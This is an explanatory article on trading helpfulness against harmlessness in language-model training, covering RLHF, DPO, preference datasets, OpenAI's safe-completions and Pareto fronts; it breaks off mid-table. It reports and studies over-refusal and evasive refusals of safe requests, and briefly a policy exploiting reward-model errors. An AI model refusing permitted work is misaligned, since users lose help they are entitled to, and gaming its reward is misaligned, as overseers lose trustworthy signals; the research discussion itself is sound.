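# Trading helpfulness against harmlessness in language models: Pareto fronts and constrained training

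## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the training that aims at both

Large language models first learn to continue text, and developers then train them to behave as assistants. In this later stage, developers usually want the assistant both to do what its user asks (helpfulness) and to avoid causing harm (harmlessness). One response serves both goals for most requests, such as a recipe or a broken spreadsheet formula, but for some requests no response does, and the developer has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. A growing set of methods scores the two goals separately, so that developers make this decision explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in the training data.

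OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives an example of a request where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing a July 4th show, working on a school project or building explosives, and the model can't tell which from the question alone. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use. The model could answer in full, with figures and a firing set-up. It could answer in part, explaining in general terms how igniters work and pointing to the manufacturer's instructions and the licensing rules, but leaving out details that someone could act on. Or it could refuse. The full answer is the most useful to the show's organiser, but it is just as useful to a bomb-maker. A refusal helps neither of them. The partial answer helps the organiser somewhat less than the full answer does, and the bomb-maker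 much less.

Safety training long focused on refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive responses, describes a recent shift in research toward explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI made that shift with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the accompanying paper, describes training that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as a safe redirection. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI says its controlled experiments gave similar results. If so, some of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness came from training models only to comply or refuse.

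### What the two goals mean

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that a helpful AI clearly attempts to perform the task or answer the question, does so concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless AI, in their account, avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely declines to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. They acknowledged that people and cultures differ over what counts as harmful, and they expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between the criteria.

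By their definition, a helpful AI should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Bomb-making instructions therefore count as unhelpful, which removes part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by definition. Researchers who want to measure the conflict drop this condition. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness only by the quality, clarity and relevance of the information. A thorough recipe for methamphetamine then counts as both helpful and extremely harmful, and a researcher can plot one score against the other.

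Over-refusal means refusing or evading a request that the model could have answered safely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates it with the prompt "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb but asks how to stop a running program. When developers train a model to reject more of the toxic prompts, it may also start to reject many that only resemble them. Refusing the Python question reduces helpfulness without preventing any harm, unlike refusing the methamphetamine question, which trades helpfulness for safety.

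Neither kind of refusal is the same as what researchers call the alignment tax, a drop in general capability caused by training for good behaviour. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for this tax in Anthropic models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their small models did worse on standard language tests after the training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it contained some. So a large model may lose no general capability and still withhold answers that it is able to give.

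### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model works as a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example responses. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the starting point for later training.

Annotators then read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. People often find this easier than writing an ideal response themselves. To turn their choices into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of each choice:

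$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change none of them. Comparisons can therefore show which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero, which has to come from another kind of label.

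Next, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, they adjust the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which amounts to making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores can be quite faithful. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted how often people would prefer one response to another very well, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

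Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

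The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the policy produces, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

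An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows why the reward model's accuracy matters. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against. Yet they used a tiny KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.001$ and divergences usually below 100, it lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

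Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward: if one response scores $\beta$ points above another, its odds against that other response grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it drops out of the score gap that Bradley-Terry requires.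 Putting that gap into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value under the reference policy. DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

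Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as RLHF in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. DPO and RLHF are exactly equivalent only for an ideal policy and annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so with finite data they can produce different policies.

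In their basic form, both methods use one preference label per pair. When one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful, someone has to decide which counts as $y_w$.

### The public preference data

Two families of public data label helpfulness and harm separately, but in different ways. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected, crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming. Workers applied their own idea of harm, and on a sample of comparisons Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. A model trained on HH-RLHF learns helpfulness largely from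 everyday tasks and harmlessness from provocations. Because workers judged each pair of responses on only one of the two, the data do not directly show when a response is better on one and worse on the other.

The harmlessness half also has a quality problem. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations whose final response the workers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 11.8% of these responses acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, though less so than the alternative. Requests for more information were counted as failures, which seems strict, but this does not affect the 43.7%. Training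 on such pairs can teach a model to treat incompetent responses as safe, and the resulting trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness then comes more from the data than from a conflict between the two goals.

For the BeaverTails dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University had annotators judge the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The responses were answers to red-teaming prompts, generated with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Annotators first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with safe answers always above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. The larger release has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each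 goal. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons, where chance agreement would be about 50%.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the double ranking with the question of how to become a serial killer. A response that complies in an orderly way ranks higher on helpfulness, while one that refuses and warns of the legal consequences ranks higher on harmlessness. Comparisons alone do not set a zero point for harm, so the researchers also use the safety labels to train a cost model, which scores harm so that anything above zero counts as unsafe.

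*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same group, adds degrees of harm. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs, labelled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately, and also gave a single overall preference in which they weighed the two themselves. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the separate judgments beat the model it started from on helpfulness in 87.4% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 94.0%, against 84.3% and 88.6% for a version trained on the overall preferences. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

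In both Peking datasets, the safety label applies to the response, so a good answer to a harmful question can be labelled safe. But the line between safe and unsafe responses is contestable. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled part of PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter rubric and found that most of the changed labels were for borderline answers that presented harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone. A factual answer to the firework question could be labelled safe or unsafe.

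Newer methods still use these datasets. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which extended DPO to several objectives, used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, and HH-RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Because the BeaverTails prompts come from red-teaming, a good score on them is only weak evidence that a model won't wrongly refuse everyday requests.

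### Dominance and the two fronts

Pareto dominance is the standard way to define when one model is better than another on two scores. As Paunova (2025) defines it in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, a policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ if $f_i(\pi) \ge f_i(\pi')$ on every objective $i$, with strict inequality on at least one. Suppose model A scores 60 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness, B scores 70 and 90, and C scores 80 and 75. B dominates A, so these two scores give no reason to choose A. The choice between B and C depends on whether ten more points of helpfulness are worth fifteen fewer points of harmlessness. On OpenAI's account, GPT-5 dominated o3 on dual-use prompts.

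The attainable front is the set of best trade-offs that any policy of a given kind could reach. Researchers observe only a measured front, which consists of the undominated points among the models they trained, as scored by a particular evaluator. It can fall short of the attainable front because training stopped early or because the researchers tried too few settings. It can also look too good, since picking the highest of several noisy scores favours models that scored well by luck. The measured front also depends on the evaluator. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* plotted some fronts with the public BeaverTails reward and cost models as judges, after using those same models to relabel the training pairs, and plotted others with GPT as the judge. A policy trained on one judge's labels has an advantage when that judge scores it, and may lose that advantage when a different judge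 does.

A developer can aim for a particular point on the front in two basic ways. The first is to maximise a weighted sum of the two scores, such as 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times harmlessness. The second is to maximise helpfulness alone under a constraint that harm must not exceed a set limit, as Dai and colleagues did. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI describes safe-completion training as maximising helpfulness subject to its safety policy, but a penalty that grows with severity looks more like weighing harm against helpfulness than setting a limit on harm.

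## Where the conflict between the two goals comes from

Developers who put a weight or a limit on harm assume that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. One explanation is that the conflict comes from the requests themselves. The details that make an answer to a dangerous question useful also make it dangerous, so no change to the training data can reconcile the goals. A rival explanation is that much of the conflict comes from how researchers collect and label the data. If annotators reward refusals and never see a good answer to a risky request, a model learns to be harmless by being unhelpful. Both explanations can be partly true. The proportions matter because developers can fix the part of the conflict that comes from the data, and only the rest needs a weight or a limit.

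### Evidence that the goals are opposed

If the goals are opposed by nature, a model's more helpful responses should tend to be its more harmful ones. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, measured this tendency in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. They gave it prompts from HH-RLHF and from SafeRLHF, one of the Peking University datasets, and scored each response with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores, which is −1 when they rank the responses in opposite orders and 1 when the orders match, was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF.

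These correlations are fairly strong, but they describe the responses Phi-2 writes, which may not be the best it could write. A model that can only comply or refuse will produce a strong negative correlation on risky prompts, even if a partial answer would score well on both goals. The scores are also rough, since the reward models agreed with annotators on only 73% to 78% of comparisons. The SafeRLHF reward models learned from that dataset's labels, so any bias in the labels carries over into the correlation.

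Another result from Fu and colleagues hints that the data matter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to imitate the preferred responses in each dataset. With HH-RLHF, its helpfulness score rose from 0.47 to 1.35 and its harmlessness score fell from −0.17 to −0.55. With SafeRLHF, helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 0.97 and harmlessness rose from −0.55 to −0.14. In both cases one score rose and the other fell, as one would expect if the goals are opposed, but which one rose depended on the dataset.

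Opposed goals should also interfere with each other during training, so that a model trained on both does worse than a model trained on one. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this on reward models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained six small base models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters) on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. They used three seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models. They then measured how often each reward model gave the correct response the highest score on three public benchmarks.

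Their main measure is retention, the share of what the two specialists could do that the mixed model can still do. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, where 1 would mean that the mixed model lost nothing. It was high for simple behaviour, such as following ordinary instructions (up to 0.96) and refusing offensive requests (0.87). It fell below 0.25 on some tests where the wrong response looks more helpful than the right one. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two goals interfere with each other inside the reward model.

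The accuracies behind these averages suggest a milder conclusion. The table gives four of these accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the models of each type. Each test item is a choice between two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Tempting wrong answers (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
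| Dangerous prompts to refuse (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Safe prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

On XSTest, the harmless-only model almost always prefers refusals, and the helpful-only model almost always prefers answers. With the two XSTest rows weighted equally, these specialists average 51% and 52%, close to chance, while the mixed model averages 75%. Only the mixed model has learned to tell dangerous prompts from those that merely sound dangerous. It still shows a loss on retention because the two specialists between them get nearly every item right.

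Tanwar and Atanasova take the harmless-only model's 74% on LLMBar as a sign that harmlessness training protects against deceptive answers, but it could also come from a bias against whichever response looks more eager to help. Such a bias would also explain why the same model picks the right response to ordinary instructions only 16% of the time, far worse than guessing. In that case, mixed training removed a bias that happened to help on LLMBar, and the model lost no real skill.

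Mixing lowers accuracy on the HH-RLHF data itself, but this may be a problem of small models. For SmolLM2, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in the GPT-2 models, though Anthropic had earlier found that its larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture.

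Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each goal, they picked the 10% of neurons (the individual units of a network's layers) with the highest average activation on that goal's data and set their activations to zero. The harmless-only models lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that each group of neurons supports one goal and suppresses the other. But damage alone could explain this pattern, because zeroing the neurons shrank the gaps between scores, which pushes any model towards guessing. The harmless-only models fell from 99% to 71% on prompts they should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% on prompts they should answer, so both figures moved towards 50%.

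Their evidence on shared neurons is stronger. About half of the neurons picked for either goal were picked for both, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, they averaged −0.04, too close to zero to show a conflict.

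Training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness seem to change some of the same neurons in opposite directions. But all 54 models were trained on HH-RLHF, and if its labels set the two goals against each other, training on them would produce the same effect even if the goals didn't have to conflict.

### How the labels taught evasion

Many early models trained by the Anthropic researchers who collected HH-RLHF gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to their own data. They compared the policy's scores during training with the scores of the responses in their comparison data. The policy's harmlessness scores were already at the upper end of the data's range, while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness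 too far and helpfulness not far enough.

The researchers thought the conflict arose partly because refusing is easy to learn. A model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline it, while helping well takes much more skill. The labelling made this worse, because red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response at each turn. The models could learn from this data what to avoid, but past the first turn of a conversation they never saw a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. The researchers called a model with this skill a "hostage negotiator". As a partial fix, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and for future work they proposed asking workers to choose the best response instead.

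Later that year, Anthropic tried another remedy. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments. They gave red-teaming prompts to a model trained only for helpfulness, then had it criticise its own answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They fine-tuned a new model on such revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. For the reinforcement-learning stage, a language model supplied the harmlessness labels by comparing pairs of responses according to one of 16 principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

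Crowdworkers compared 52-billion-parameter models in open-ended conversations. The models trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive.

Some of this improvement comes from a change in how workers rated responses. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The models trained on human harmlessness labels had learned from older comparisons made without that instruction, so they were rated lower for evasiveness that their training had rewarded. Their harmlessness ratings even fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attributed to growing evasiveness. But on an absolute scale of harm, measured with 64 red-teaming prompts, the same models kept getting less harmful. The comparison is therefore better evidence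 that a model can be harmless without being evasive than that the constitutional models were less harmful.

Over-optimisation also persisted after the labels were replaced. With too much training, the constitutional models became harsh with users or added stock reassurances to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did making the model's comparison labels less extreme.

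### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI developed safe-completion training, which changes what counts as success on a risky request, partly because refusal training depended too much on wording. For example, o3 fully answered a firework question phrased as a technical problem, giving currents and component specifications, but refused when the request for the same figures began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A model that behaves this way can't be relied on for either safety or helpfulness.

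As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, training starts with example answers of three kinds: direct answers, general guidance without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores a response's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

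Suppose a full answer to the firework question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The reward is the product of the two scores, so this answer earns 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The general explanation earns the most, whereas a scheme that rewarded only correct refusals would not favor it. The product does not strictly enforce the safety policy, though. A borderline answer with scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns 0.45, more than the bare refusal.

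The helpfulness score counts indirect help, so a well-reasoned refusal can score highly. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that it depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. The model should still refuse if the user states a harmful intent, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

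OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. A reasoning model graded the answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

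In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones, on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2, and concrete alternatives or a partial answer get 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. The grader also scored helpfulness only for safe responses, so each model's average covers a different set of answers.

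OpenAI's human evaluation avoids both problems. Reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or its helpfulness scale. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the figures were 90% and 85% for safety, and 56% and 32% for helpfulness. The controlled pair differed only in safety training, so its result is good evidence that refusal training had made the model less helpful than it needed to be for safety.

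Biology was a harder test, because detailed answers to ordinary-looking questions can be highly dangerous. On 620 biological-risk prompts, the safe-completion version matched the refusal-trained version on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI also rated the severity of the unsafe answers and found moderate or high potential for harm in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

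Other developers have moved in a similar direction while keeping more of the refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, though without a combined score like OpenAI's. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) changes how the model refuses but not which requests it refuses. The model now explains its refusal and suggests something constructive.

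### Whether the prompts set the ceiling

The training prompts may also contribute to the conflict. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that most prompts test only one of the two goals. A request for a bomb recipe mostly tests safety, while a request for a cake recipe mostly tests helpfulness. Training on a mixture of such prompts teaches a model to refuse the first kind and answer the second, but not to be both safe and helpful in the same response.

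Huang and colleagues sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt. If good responses existed but were rare, more sampling should have found them. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and larger samples did not help. Larger samples did not improve training either. A Llama 3 model trained with DPO on pairs built from 16 samples per prompt gave harmless responses to 99.5% of the harmlessness test prompts, and its helpfulness win rate was 54.4%, compared with 50% for the starting model. With 64 samples, the figures were 99.4% and 54.3%. Training for helpfulness alone had reached a win rate of 68.3%, but with only 30% harmless responses.

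Huang and colleagues' method, MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation), finds prompts on which the model's responses score low for helpfulness and uses a language model to combine each with a different request, so that the new prompt requires both help and caution. For DPO, the chosen response is the most helpful of the safe ones, and the rejected response is the least helpful of the unsafe ones. They replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples. In one comparison, their model reached 96.5% harmless responses and a 79.1% win rate, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for DPO on the unmodified mixture. The best of the other methods reached about 95% and 69%.

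MORA's results are good, but they do not show that it removed the conflict on risky requests. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model that refused everything in the first set and answered everything in the second would score perfectly on both. MORA seems to reduce the damage that safety training does to ordinary answers, which is a useful gain. Fusing a harmful question with a legitimate one gives the model something it can safely help with, but does not make the harmful question easier to answer. If 64 attempts at a harmful question yield nothing both safe and useful, the most likely reason is that hardly any such answer exists, which supports the view that the goals inherently conflict on these prompts.

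Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, locate a conflict in particular attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. For each head $h$ they computed

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2} \cdot S(h)$$

The vectors $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{util}}$ are the directions in which safety training and training on general tasks would change the head. The fraction is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. The factor $S(h)$ is larger for heads that matter more to general tasks than to refusing. Cai and colleagues then ran safety training on only a quarter of the heads at a time. On Qwen2.5-7B, training the highest-scoring quarter cut average performance on general tasks from 76.9% to 54.8%. Training the lowest-scoring quarter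 left it at 73.3% and gave slightly better safety.

On Llama-3.1-8B the choice of heads mattered less. General performance was 36.8% after safety training on all heads, 57.8% after training on a random quarter of them, and 61.3% after training on the lowest-scoring quarter, so most of the benefit there came from changing fewer heads. The general tasks tested knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the experiment concerns the alignment tax. It shows that developers can avoid some of the loss in general performance by choosing what to update, but it has no bearing on how much help a model can safely give with a risky request.

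### What better data can and cannot remove

Some of the conflict arises because the model has not learned to give a better response that exists, and better data can remove this part. Examples include evasive replies to sensitive questions, refusals of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and refusals that offer no explanation or alternative. In each case the model could help more without doing more harm, so it is below the attainable Pareto front, and better labels or rewards can move it closer. OpenAI's controlled comparison is the best evidence for this, because only the safety training changed and independent reviewers preferred the result.

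Better data cannot resolve the conflict when the content the user wants is itself harmful. For example, a model either gives a user a working recipe for methamphetamine or withholds it. A developer can raise the helpfulness score of a refusal by giving credit for explanations and alternatives, but this changes what the score measures and leaves the user's request unmet. When Bai and colleagues had their model revise its answers to red-teaming prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. Most people would consider the revised wifi answer better, but it doesn't help the user get into the neighbour's network.

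None of these studies measured the size of the remaining part of the conflict. To measure it, researchers could ask skilled writers for the best safe answer to each of many risky prompts, then have annotators compare it with a full answer on direct helpfulness alone. The gap would show how much helpfulness is lost to safety itself rather than to the model's avoidable faults. It would probably be small on average across all the requests an assistant receives, but large in fields such as biology and computer security, where legitimate users often need the same details as malicious ones.

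In those fields, much of the remaining conflict arises because the model doesn't know who is asking, as with the firework question, and more preference data cannot provide that information.

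## Weighted sums and the points they can reach

Where no answer serves both goals fully, a developer can decide how much each goal counts and train the model on the total. A weighted sum does this with one number, $w$, between 0 and 1. If $r_H(x,y)$ is a response's helpfulness score and $r_S(x,y)$ its harmlessness score, the combined score is

$$R_w(x,y) = w\, r_H(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_S(x,y)$$

Training then runs as in ordinary RLHF, with $R_w$ as the reward. To get a range of trade-offs, developers train one model for each of several weights and plot the results. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper that extended DPO to several objectives, describes this procedure. The plotted models give a measured front. Whether this front can match the attainable front depends on which policies a weighted sum can pick out.

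### The best policy for a given weight

With the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a weight has the same form as the best policy for a single reward:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_w(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why nothing beats it, rewrite the training objective for one prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_w] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

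The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_w$. So $\pi_w$ is the only optimum.

A small $\beta$ makes this policy choose the highest-scoring response almost every time, and a large $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model can answer a dual-use prompt, such as the firework question, in four ways. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

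| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| B, partial answer | 8 | 6 | $6+2w$ |
| D, hedged answer | 3 | 8 | $8-5w$ |
| C, refusal | 0 | 10 | $10-10w$ |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest weighted score. That is the refusal when $w$ is below 1/3, the partial answer between 1/3 and 3/4, and the full answer above 3/4. The hedged answer never has the highest score. It comes closest at $w = 1/3$, where it scores 6.33 and the refusal and partial answer both score 6.67.

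Yet none of the other three answers dominates D, because A and B are less harmless and C is less helpful. A policy that randomly gives B with probability 3/8 and C with probability 5/8 does dominate it. That policy averages 3 for helpfulness, the same as D, and 8.5 for harmlessness, half a point higher. If only averages matter, nothing is lost when the weighted sum doesn't select D.

Averages may not be all that matters, though. Under the mixed policy, three users in eight get the partial answer and five get a refusal to the same question, so none of them receives an answer that scores 8.5. A developer may want every answer to score at least 7 for harmlessness, which no value of $w$ can express. That developer would rule out B and then prefer D to C.

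### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the policy no longer jumps from one answer to the next. The table below applies the formula with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each of the four answers with probability 1/4.

| $w$ | A | B | D | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.5 | 9.7 |
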